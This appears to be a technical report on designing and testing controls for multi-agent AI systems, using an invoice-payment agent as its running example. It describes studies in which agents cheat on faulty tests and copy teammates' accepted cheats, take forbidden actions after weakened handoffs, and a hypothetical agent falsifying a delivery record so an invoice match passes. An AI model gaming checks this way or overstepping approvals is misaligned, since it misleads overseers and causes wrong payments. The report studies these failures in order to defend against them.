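| The invoice agent, to the exceptions agent | "480 of 500 cartons arrived. Supplier sent a corrected invoice for $11,904 and has changed its account to 4402." |
| The exceptions agent, to the payments agent | "Discrepancy resolved. Pay $11,904 to 4402." |

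The payments agent then pays. The claim "has changed its account" was a guess based on an email, but the exceptions agent couldn't tell it apart from the carton count, which came from the warehouse.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss when an agent searches the web. The next component usually receives the query, the results and the answer, but not the first agent's uncertainty about whether it searched for the right thing. That component may also fail to check whether the evidence is weak. In a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had found any real evidence.

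### Warnings that lose their force

An agent can receive a warning in a handoff and still take the action it warns against. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated office tasks such as sending a document to a vendor before the security team had approved it. One model call correctly identified the missing approval, a second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The third call never took the forbidden action when the handoff contained the original finding unchanged, but took it in 60.8% of cases when the handoff left the approval for the next agent to sort out. One handoff mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality.

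The researchers then added parts of the original finding back to weakened handoffs:

| What they restored | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| The unmet condition ("approval is missing") | 73.4% |
| Who can resolve it | 21.9% |
| What the agent may do instead | 10.9% |
| The instruction to stop | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Even if the note "Bank details unconfirmed" had reached the payments agent, it might not have stopped the payment, because it is only an unmet condition, not an instruction. "Do not pay until a clerk has phoned the supplier" would be much safer.

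The percentages are weak evidence of what happens in ordinary work, because many of the handoffs deliberately played down the problem and the last model had instructions not to let mere caveats stop it. Models also differed widely. Across all kinds of handoff, GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning took them in 58.3% of cases.

### Summaries of summaries

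In a long task, each agent may write its note from the previous agent's note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played once each and passed on a note of up to 300 characters, enough to state all the rules.

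All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. GPT-6 Astra lost the least, 19% of what the single agent had learned, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost the most, 48%. A new agent with the full record of earlier games did about as well as one that had played them, so changing agents didn't cause the loss. For the stronger models, most of it came from repeated summarising. In the ten games where each model had lost most, letting the writer of each note read the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, with notes of the same length.

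When one of these two models got a rule wrong in a note, the next note repeated the mistake in about half of cases or more and corrected it in a fifth or fewer.

Liu also asked GPT-6.1 Sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. The ledger didn't help. The average score was 1.57 out of 5 with it and 1.65 without it. This is weaker evidence against structured records than it seems, because in these games the writer often had not seen enough to work out the rule and so had nothing useful to enter. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the first model had already found the problem, and the record only had to preserve it.

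When an accounts department's invoice agent has unconfirmed bank details, it can record that in a form field for the next agent. But suppose a fraudster changes a supplier's phone number in March, asks about payment dates in April and sends a new account number in May. If a different agent handles each message, none of them has enough information to flag the fraud. Someone would have to read the original messages together to detect it.

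### How groups of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced a list of 14 types of failure that later studies have built on. They collected 1,642 runs from seven systems, mostly on programming and maths tasks, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The systems failed 41% to 87% of the time. The failures fall into three categories:

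| Category | Share of failures | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not noticing that the task is finished, ignoring its requirements |
| Problems between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning, drifting off the task, guessing instead of asking |
| Checking the work | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

Lost context made up only 2.8% of the failures and withheld information less than 1%. These shares may be too low, since an agent may have guessed only because an earlier note left something out. Cemri and colleagues warn that different causes can look the same in a log.

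In one run, an agent knew which username format a login required but didn't tell its supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Those failures were visible, but according to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish without any error signal, as the carton payment would.

Many of the systems already had a checking agent, but it often checked only superficial things, such as whether a program would compile. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved one system's success by 15.6%. For the invoice agent, checking against the goal would mean verifying that the carton supplier will get the money, not just that $11,904 is 480 × $24.80.

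### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. The table shows the average success of a single agent and how much better or worse the groups did relative to it:

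| Task | Single agent's success | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suited groups of agents because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and the groups used up their budget on messages about work that a single agent could finish in three steps.

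In the study, single agents failed 53% of tasks on average. Groups of agents that worked independently, with a program joining their answers, failed 63%, and groups with a coordinator that checked the work failed 54%. A coordinator therefore seems to prevent most of the added failures, but these groups took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The study's error multipliers, 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. Measured by failed tasks, the multiplier was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

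Groups of agents also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that threshold still holds, better models strengthen the case for using one agent, because a single agent will exceed the threshold on more tasks.

Newer models share information better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of four agents on decisions such as whom to hire. All four agents were given the same facts favouring the wrong option, and each also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even with the best model, discussion did not fully make up for splitting the facts among agents.

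Liu's results also suggest this. GPT-6 Astra lost a smaller share than weaker models, and its losses were mostly in games that the weaker models could barely learn. A better model may therefore handle a company's current handoffs well but start losing information when the company gives it harder work.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that see each other's work can also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly.

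GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, a shared record labelled each program as accepted if it passed the tests. 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

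Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the cheat was already labelled as accepted.

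Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating also started without a planted example. In teams told that programs passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. The study doesn't show how often a first cheat occurs among agents that companies use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread between agents, though the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

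An invoice agent could cheat by changing the warehouse's record from 480 cartons to 500 so the three-way match passes. If the shared record then lists the invoice as "accepted", every other agent can copy the cheat. The company should stop agents from editing delivery records, and label an invoice as accepted only after it passes a check that the agent can't influence. Hiding rejected cheats from other agents also seems sensible, although Vaid did not test this.

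Handing work to a fresh agent can reduce cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued the same conversation cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

### Why a second agent is a weak check

Suppose the company adds a checking agent that runs on the same model as the exceptions agent and reads the same note. The note doesn't mention that the account is unconfirmed, so the checker can approve the payment only by making the same assumption. A better model would have the same problem unless it noticed that something was missing.

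Models often fail to notice omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find errors in written reasoning, and missing steps were the hardest to detect. Models found 31% of them when given a general request to check, and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error to look for. A checker's instructions should therefore include specific questions, such as "Where did this account number come from?"

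Using the same model to check its own answers adds a second weakness. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found, in tests with medical images, that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. This happened even in a fresh conversation that didn't reveal which model had written the answer.

Suppose the exceptions agent misses 10% of forged accounts. If a checker also misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, only 1% get past both. If their mistakes are correlated, and the checker misses 60% of the forgeries that the first agent missed, 6% get past both.

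A model from another developer is usually a better checker than one from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer, but also when both are accurate. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the defects reported in two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both and by 37% to 46% when different models did them, a modest reduction. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded agents' work, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

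No model can determine from the note alone whether the account belongs to the supplier. The most useful check gets new evidence, for example by comparing the account number with the supplier record or phoning the supplier. Ordinary code can do the comparison without the model's blind spots.

### A better handoff

The harness already sends the task's limits, deadline and idempotency key with each handoff. It should also send what the first agent knows, with facts, assumptions and open questions in separate fields:

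| Field | For the carton payment | Source or person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The company ordered 500 cartons and received 480 | Purchase order and delivery record |
| Assumption | The supplier has changed banks | The supplier's email on Friday evening |
| Open question | Does the account ending 4402 belong to the supplier? | An accounts clerk, by phone |
| Stop | Do not pay until the clerk has confirmed the account | The harness |
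| Meanwhile | Continue with other invoices | The invoice agent |

The harness should check any entry that the model labels a fact. It can require a link to a record in one of the company's own systems, and file any entry without one under assumptions. The new account number would then stay an assumption however confidently an agent described it.

The receiving agent's harness should check the handoff before accepting the task. It can refuse if a field is empty, if a fact has no source, or if the requested action conflicts with the stop field. Sun and colleagues found that instructing the last model to check for authorisation cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to between 0% and 1.6%. But the handoffs remained damaged, so an agent further down the chain could still have acted on them. The harness should therefore send a faulty handoff back for correction, even if the receiving agent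 would have handled it safely.

All the agents should also work from one record of the task that keeps the original emails and tool results. Each new summary can then draw on that record instead of the previous summary, as in Liu's more successful chain. The record should also include the hold on the carton payment, which only the employee who confirmed the account should be able to lift. An agent doesn't need to see the whole record; a payments agent, for example, doesn't need the supplier's emails.

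### When to hand off at all

Handoffs have advantages. An agent with one specialised job needs fewer tools and narrower permissions, so a mistake or a planted instruction can do less damage. Several agents can also cover more ground. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 software projects for security flaws, and they found 266 flaws. Agents working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21 with about a quarter of the computing, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. Per unit of computing, the two methods did about equally well in the code that both searched, so the groups' main benefit was variety.

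*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a way to think about the trade-off. A single agent may make more mistakes as its history grows. Splitting the task gives each agent a shorter history, but every handoff has a cost, which the paper calls the handoff tax. Leaving aside the effect of a longer history, the tax is

*h* = ln(success rate with the full record) − ln(success rate with the summary)

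If an agent completes its part 95% of the time with the full record and 90% with a summary, *h* is about 0.054. Three such handoffs multiply the whole task's chance of success by (0.90 ÷ 0.95)³, or about 0.85. The shorter histories would have to raise that chance by about 18% to offset this loss.

Processing an invoice takes a few steps, each dependent on the last, so one agent should probably read the documents, match them, draft any questions and prepare the payment. Moving money still needs a separate permission, but ordinary code can hold it instead of an agent. That code can take the invoice number, look up the account and the approval in the company's own records without needing a summary, and refuse to pay if either is missing.

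## Specifying and testing the controls before deployment

A program that refuses to pay without an approval on file is one of many controls, and different people usually set them up. A finance manager chooses the approval limits, an engineer writes the retry code, and the bank decides how long its idempotency keys last. Each of them can do this well and still rely on an assumption that another control makes false. The company therefore needs one specification that lists every action the agent can take and the rules that apply to each action.

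### The control table

For the invoice agent, the specification could fit in one table:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Approval | Retry rule | If nobody is available | Outside contact | Handoff rule | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and match documents | Nothing to undo | None | Up to three tries | Allowed | None | Any agent on the case | On-call person |
| Change an invoice's status or cost code | Yes, if the harness saved the old value | None | Check the value, then repeat | Up to 200 a night | Suppliers see it only after the commit | Invoice agent only | On-call person |
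| Pass a case to the exceptions agent | Yes, until that agent acts | None | Once, unless the facts change | Allowed | None | No further handoffs | On-call person |
| Email a supplier | No | A clerk, for free text | No automatic resend | Draft only | Address on record only | Sending program only | On-call person |
| Pay up to $10,000 to a known account | At a cost, if the supplier agrees | Only if the 30-day total passes $10,000 | Same key | Queued | Bank only | Payment program, by invoice number | On-call person or finance manager |
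| Pay more, or pay a new account | At a cost, or not at all | Finance manager | Same key | Queued | Bank only | Payment program, by invoice number | On-call person or finance manager |
| Cancel a scheduled payment | Yes, by scheduling it again | None | Repeat until the bank confirms | Allowed | Bank only | Any agent on the case | Finance manager |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Until a payment uses them | Two employees | Not applicable | Refused | Phone call by a clerk | Never to an agent | Manager of supplier records |

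Two reasonable rules conflict in the last row of the table. An overnight policy might let the agent change bank details during the day with approval, but the controls on outgoing email work only if the agent can never edit the supplier record. The table uses the stricter rule.

The limit of 200 status changes a night is based on how long they would take to repair. If the agent misreads a rule and the log of old values turns out to be useless, a clerk who needs two minutes per invoice can correct 200 in just under seven hours, about one working day.

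The harness never resends an email automatically, because few email systems accept idempotency keys and a missing email usually does less harm than a duplicate. If the question about the twenty cartons doesn't arrive, the invoice waits until a clerk notices, but a supplier who receives a promise of payment twice may expect two payments.

Cancelling a scheduled payment needs no approval at any hour, even though making one does. The worst likely result is a late payment to a supplier. If cancelling needed the same approval, a mistaken payment found on Saturday could still go out on Monday morning. An unusual number of cancellations should trigger an alert, since a faulty agent could cancel every payment.

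The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a company that sorted its agent's work in a similar way. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and does not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. The company can revoke a permission given to the wrong person, but it cannot undo the disclosure of anything that person has already read.

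### How sound controls can pay twice

Suppose the carton supplier has confirmed its new account by phone and a manager is working late on Friday. Every step below follows a sensible rule:

| Time | Event | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6.45 pm | The manager approves one payment of $11,904, valid for 24 hours | Approvals expire |
| 6.52 pm | The harness requests the payment. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost | The manager is still watching |
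| 6.55 pm | Four more payments time out, and the harness stops calling the bank | Stop after five unclear outcomes |
| 7 pm | The manager leaves, and the gateway refuses all payment requests until Monday | No unattended payments |
| Saturday, 6 pm | The harness disables automatic retries and asks the accounts staff to phone the bank | Don't retry with a key that is about to expire |
| 6.45 pm | The approval expires | Approvals expire |
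| 6.52 pm | The bank deletes the key | The bank keeps keys for 24 hours |
| Monday, 8 am | A second agent takes over the weekend queue, which lists the invoice as "not paid, approval expired" | Share the backlog |
| 8.10 am | The second agent asks for a new approval, and another manager gives it | An expired approval needs a new decision |
| 8.12 am | The harness sends the request with the original key. The bank no longer recognises it and pays again | One key for each intended payment |

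The supplier now has $23,808. The message asking someone to phone the bank is still unread in the accounts inbox. Disabling automatic retries didn't help, because the harness treated Monday's request as a new payment with its own approval.

A rule in AWS's gateway about earlier payments would probably have missed the duplicate too, because a new session on Monday has no record of Friday's request. The approval, the key and the gateway's history had all lapsed long before the accounts staff returned, 61 hours after the manager left. The invoice's status was also wrong, because the queue had changed it from "unknown" to "not paid".

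To prevent the second payment, the company needs one permanent payment record for each invoice, stored outside any agent, with the status "not requested", "unknown", "paid" or "failed". The harness sets the status to "unknown" before it contacts the bank, and only evidence from the bank can change it after that. The payment program refuses every new request for an invoice marked "unknown", even if a manager has just approved it.

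Other changes would settle the matter sooner:

- The weekend rule lets the harness resend a payment that a manager has already approved, with the same key, while the approval and the key are both valid. Once the bank was working again on Saturday morning, one resend would have returned the original result.
- When an approval expires after the harness has sent the request, the system asks a named person to find out what happened. It does not ask for another approval.
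- The approval screen shows every earlier request for the invoice.
- The second agent's harness reads the payment record itself, not a status copied into a queue.

With these changes, the second agent sees on Monday that the invoice is marked "unknown" and skips it. A clerk phones the bank, learns that the payment went through on Friday, and marks the invoice as paid.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* warns about recovery mechanisms that work in isolation but fail in combination. Its suggestion to switch to an alternative tool when one fails could cause this problem. Switching is fine for looking up an exchange rate, but if the invoice agent switched to a second bank after a timeout, it could pay twice, because the second bank would have no record of the first bank's key.

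A team can look for such clashes before launch by taking the table's seven columns of rules two at a time, which gives 21 pairs, and asking what happens when both rules apply at once. The Friday case involved at least four, so the team should also walk through a few long scenarios that include a weekend. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from four other countries, recommends a more formal method, System Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers who use it ask how each control could do harm by being absent, being present when it shouldn't be, coming at the wrong time, or lasting too long or too short. Asking how the idempotency key's duration could do harm would have exposed the problem.

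### Six tests

The next step is to cause failures deliberately, which engineers call *fault injection*. The company needs a simulated bank that works like the real one, produces faults on command and keeps a ledger that the agents can't read. The testers then compare the ledger with what the agents report.

| Test | What the testers do | The controls pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | The stand-in bank pays but doesn't answer | The ledger shows one payment |
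| Late commit | The bank holds the request for 11 minutes, 3 hours or 40 hours, then pays | The ledger shows one payment, and nobody created a new key |
| Missing approver | Neither the manager nor the deputy answers | No money moves, and the request expires |
| Revoked token | Someone revokes the agent's token halfway through a task | The next call fails, including calls by other agents under the same grant |
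| Restored backup | The testers replace the payment records with last night's copy | No invoice gets paid again |
| Stop order | The on-call person stops everything in the middle of a busy queue | The last side effect comes within the target time |

The missing-approver test needs two versions, one where the approval system works but nobody replies and one where the system is down, because software may handle these differently. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default whenever approval arrangements fail.

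The testers should revoke the token after the gateway has permitted one call. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some systems check permissions only when they start, so an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. If the testers revoke the token before the task begins, they will miss this fault.

Restoring a backup is the test that a company is most likely to forget. Suppose the payment database fails at 4 pm and staff restore the copy from 2 am. The database will now list every invoice the agent has paid since 2 am as unpaid. If the harness used random keys, the restored copy won't contain the ones created after 2 am, so the agent will create new keys and pay those invoices again. Keys built from the invoice and instalment numbers will be the same both times, so the bank can recognise them until they expire. After any restoration, the harness should stay in read-only mode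 until someone has compared the records with the bank's list of payments, including those still in progress.

The stop test must measure the time from pressing the stop button to the last side effect, which may come after every agent has halted. Suppose the on-call person presses the button. The invoice agent halts after 4 seconds, the payments agent finishes its current call and halts after 40 seconds, and an email already in the outgoing queue leaves after 3 minutes. The stopping time is 3 minutes. A payment scheduled for Monday doesn't count towards that time, but the test is not over until someone has cancelled the payment or decided to keep it. The team should repeat the test during a retry and during a handoff, and record the longest time, since an average would hide the worst case.

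The person who will be on call should run the stop test from their own phone, without help from whoever built the system. The EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state". For the invoice agent, a safe state would mean that no new calls go out and that staff have a list of every payment whose outcome is unclear.

A simulated clock lets testers cover a weekend in a few minutes, but only if the test harness, the gateway and the stand-in bank all use it. A rented gateway will run on real time, so at least one test should last from a real Friday to a real Monday. AWS advises setting a target recovery time for each kind of failure and repeating the exercises outside the live system every quarter.

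Outgoing messages need tests too. Google and several Singapore agencies tested whether an agent that helped people apply for social assistance would leave out irrelevant personal details. IMDA reports that the agent often included them. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had been given. The testers could put another supplier's prices in the invoice agent's history and check whether they appear in its drafts.

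### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose the controls pass the lost-reply test 300 times in a row. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a control passes 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%. The bound falls to about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that received no reply to a thousand payment requests would pay about ten suppliers twice.

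Lost replies are rare. If one real payment in 500 loses its reply, a 1% failure rate in this test means at most one double payment from this cause in 50,000 payments. Dropping the reply in every test payment is therefore far more informative than running the same number of ordinary payments, because most of those would not lose their replies.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real cases. Running one invoice through fixed code 300 times is closer to a single trial, because the code does the same thing each time, so the invoices, amounts, delays and order of events all have to vary. The bound also doesn't cover fraud, because fraudsters look for the case that fails.

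If the 200th trial fails and the team fixes the fault, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system. A new model version also restarts the count for anything that depends on the model's choices. IMDA lists model updates and changes to tools among the events that should trigger a review. Controls in ordinary code need less retesting, since a new model doesn't change the code.

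### Log-only trials and staged release

Tests with invented invoices can't cover everything that real suppliers do. A company can also test its rules on real work by running them in *log-only mode*, in which the gateway records what each rule would have decided but doesn't enforce it. AWS offers this mode for its gateway. Because the new rules block nothing in this mode, staff have to keep releasing payments by hand.

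The trial should include a month-end, when invoices pile up. Staff should then check which of the payments the rules would have refused were proper. Suppose the rules would have refused 120 of 2,000 payments, and 100 of those 120 were proper. Enforcing the rules would hold up 5% of payments for no benefit, so someone has to adjust the rules. Staff should also check a sample of the payments the rules would have permitted, because complaints won't reveal a rule that is too permissive.

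Log-only trials are good at exposing small errors in rules. For example, when an AWS rule counts actions, it includes the request under review, so a rule written to permit "fewer than three" payments permits only two. AWS also accepts at most 25 rules about past events in one set, so teams with a long specification may need to enforce some of its limits elsewhere.

However, a log-only trial can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. Under enforcement, the gateway records a refused call in the history as an error, but in log-only mode the call presumably goes ahead and is recorded as a success. Rules applied to later calls may then give different results. The company therefore still needs to run tests against the stand-in bank with the rules enforced.

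After that, the agent can start real work in stages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025. According to IMDA, GovTech limited the agents to low-risk systems and did not let them connect to outside tools through MCP. During this first stage, GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. The second stage gives the agents to developers in other government agencies and later to contractors.

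The invoice agent could begin by paying known suppliers up to $500 during office hours, then take on larger amounts, and only later work in the evening with someone on call. If the first 300 payments are all correct, the error rate is probably below 1% and the average loss at most about $5 per payment. With the same evidence, a $10,000 limit would allow an average loss of about $100 per payment, so the agent should make more correct payments before the limit is raised. Each stage also needs a written rule for returning to the previous one, and a single duplicate payment or payment to a wrong account should be enough to trigger it.

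### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's framework, the joint guidance from the cyber agencies and Article 14 of the EU AI Act overlap on approval and stopping, but not on much else:

| Point | Singapore's framework | Joint guidance | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | For high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments | For high-impact actions, which designers or operators choose | People can override or reverse the system's output |
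| Retries | Alerts on repeated tool calls | Stop and escalate when uncertain | No rule |
| Nobody available | Refuse by default | No rule on working hours | No rule on working hours |
| Handoffs | Structured messages and recorded delegation | Expiry times and a recorded chain of permission | No rule |
| Stopping | Pause or terminate, depending on the alert | Interruption during a task | A stop button or similar procedure |
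| Testing | Whole workflows, many times, then gradual release | Fault injection, simulated attacks and phased release | Outside this article |

Singapore's framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The joint guidance is also only advice.

Article 14 will bind only high-risk systems, and it does not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the invoice agent probably falls outside Article 14. That could change if the company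 also used it to judge the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers.

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* lists security risks, including attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and permissions, insecure messages between agents, and cascading failures. The list is useful for choosing which attacks to test, but none of its ten headings covers duplicate actions or out-of-hours operation.

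The most serious disagreement is about whether the invoice agent should exist. The cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August after an incident. Moving money is hard to call low-risk. IMDA is more permissive and describes arrangements where a person approves only payments above a set amount. A company that follows the stricter advice would let the agent read, match and draft, and leave every payment to staff. That seems a sensible place to start, and the company would lose only part of the benefit.

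The joint guidance also recommends having several agents approve moderate-risk actions. Agents often share blind spots, so comparing a new account number with the supplier record would be a better second check than another agent's approval.

None of these documents sets a payment threshold, a maximum stopping time or a number of clean trials, and none explains what to do when a payment may or may not have gone through. A company could therefore follow all of them and still pay for the cartons twice. Leaving these choices open is reasonable in general guidance because they depend on the company's bank, staff and suppliers.

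### The cost of controls

Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month and 50 need approval. At four minutes each and $60 an hour for a manager's time, approvals cost $200 a month. They pay for themselves if they prevent one wrong payment of $11,904 every five years. If all 1,000 invoices needed approval, the cost would be $4,000 a month. Approvals would then have to prevent such a payment every three months, and the manager would check each invoice much less carefully.

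A common objection is that too many controls push staff to bypass them. A clerk with an angry supplier on the phone may pay manually outside the system, ask for a permanent exemption, or lend someone a login. We lack direct measurements of how often this happens with agents, but designers clearly expect it. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to reduce friction. An attacker who takes over a minor tool then uses that access to change contracts and approve payments.

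GovTech responded to friction by changing its controls so that people had less to do, while still limiting the agents. It let developers run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval, and it removed a complicated local setup that developers had needed to use approved tools.

The objection therefore applies mainly to controls that interrupt people. Staff don't notice an idempotency key, a permanent payment record or a comparison of account numbers until one prevents a mistake. A company that worries that staff will bypass controls should automate these first and require approvals only for decisions that need a person. It should also provide a fast official route for urgent payments, with a named manager and a review the next day, so that clerks in a hurry have no reason to work around the controls.

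A company can detect bypassing of its controls by counting payments made outside the agent, exemptions that never end, and approvals that take two seconds. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping.

A rule that delays many proper payments and has never caught a bad one is a candidate for removal. The company can put it back into log-only mode for a month to see what it would have stopped. The stop button and the restored-backup procedure can't be judged this way, because they may go unused for years and still be worth having.
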